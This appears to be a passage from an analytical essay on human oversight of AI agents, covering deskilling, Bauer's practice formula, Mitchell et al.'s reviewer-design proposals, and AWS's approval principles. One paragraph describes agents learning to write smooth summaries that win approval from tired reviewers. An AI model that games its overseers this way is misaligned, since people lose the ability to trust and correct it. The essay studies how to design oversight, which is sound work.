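Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calls this the sharpest evidence that such skill declines, but adds that other researchers have contested the causal interpretation and that the study carries a correction. It compared two periods rather than randomized groups, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Perhaps the doctors could still recognize an adenoma as well as before but had got used to a machine drawing their attention to it. Under either explanation, they would be more likely to miss one when examining a patient without the AI.

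Bauer also offers a formula for how much practice people need. Let h be the share of cases a person works through properly instead of just approving, π the AI's failure rate, φ the speed at which people learn from its failures and γ the speed at which they forget. The smallest share that keeps skill constant is

h = γ / (φπ + γ).

This can be read as a balance between learning and forgetting. Learning happens at the rate φπh, because a person learns only by working through a case where the AI fails, and forgetting happens at the rate γ(1 − h). Setting the two equal gives the formula. With Bauer's figures, a software developer whose AI fails 30% of the time has to work through 75% of cases, and a radiologist whose AI fails 10% of the time has to work through 92%. As π approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, so people can safely hand over less work to a better AI.

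The direction of this result is plausible, but the numbers are hard to believe. With the radiology figures, the person would have to work through more than half of the cases even if the AI were always wrong. The formula also counts only the AI's failures as chances to learn. But a clerk who reads an invoice without seeing the model's answer gets practice whether or not the model was right, and can also learn from seeded errors. The company should still take from the formula that clerks need scheduled practice, because it won't happen by itself once the model is good.

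### Whether people should approve individual cases

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents have to follow long streams of plans and actions, approve one request after another and stay ready for a rare emergency. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept them competent. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write smooth summaries.

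Their answer is to redesign agents and jobs around the overseer. Among other things, they propose that:

- reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- agents present a finished unit of work for review, instead of interrupting at every step
- organizations watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same
- organizations plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses them a break, other work or retraining
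- reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI
- nobody reviews work whose approval benefits them

The position paper doesn't test the package as a whole. The evidence for planting errors is fairly encouraging, but recording a view first didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

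They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while a plan is still unfolding. That difference is real, but it supports giving people fewer authorizations as much as it supports making each one more thoughtful. More careful reviews take longer. If a better design raises the checking time in the opening example from 10 minutes to 15, the limit on output falls from sixfold to fourfold.

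Amazon became the best-known critic of case-by-case approval in 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing…* traces the criticism to an interview that Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, gave The Register in June. Brandwine put it more mildly than the headline, saying that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". People asked to approve an agent's actions repeatedly do it well at first, then acceptably, and soon poorly, much as nurses stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Since at least 2017, Brandwine had been making the underlying point that people get used to shortcuts when nothing bad happens.

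On April 2, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of its response to a US government request for advice on securing agents. AWS warns that if every action needs approval, approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate", and people get blamed for errors they never had a fair chance of catching. But it still wants a person to decide on actions with serious consequences, including financial transactions. AWS says a company can move to reviewing one type of operation afterward, and eventually stop reviewing it, as records show that the person and the agent keep agreeing. The company should go back to prior approval if the results get worse, and some limits should stay permanently.

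For routine work, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests approving a pattern once instead of reviewing each request. The invoice company's finance director might approve a monthly payment of up to $5,000 to the landlord's listed account, and code would then pass every invoice that fits. The director's workload would then depend on the number of patterns, not the number of invoices. But one careless approval can let through hundreds of bad payments. AWS therefore recommends keeping each approval narrow and easy to withdraw, and making riskier ones expire or ruling them out. It also recommends using fixed rules to decide which requests are risky, because text that can mislead the agent could also mislead a model making that decision.

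Auditing samples scales even better, because 3,000 cases with no errors are enough to show an error rate below 0.1% whether the company processes 10,000 invoices a day or ten million. But an audit doesn't stop most errors, so it works for mistakes the company can reverse but not for payments to strangers.

AWS sells tools for controlling agents, so it gains if companies replace reviewers with rules. Yet Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon itself added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes after a series of incidents, some of which internal documents linked to such changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page.

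Like AWS, Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits on what an agent may do without approval, and automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgment. AWS also accepts that a few decisions need a person's full attention. The harder disagreement is about whether people who no longer handle cases can still write good rules for them. For example, a finance director who hasn't read an invoice in two years may not know that suppliers have started putting two bank accounts on a page.

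Audits can keep staff in practice if auditors type the values from the original invoice without seeing the model's answer, because they are then doing the old job on a small scale. If clerks take turns auditing, and the people who write the rules do some of it too, they all get this practice from the same work that produces the company's error estimate.
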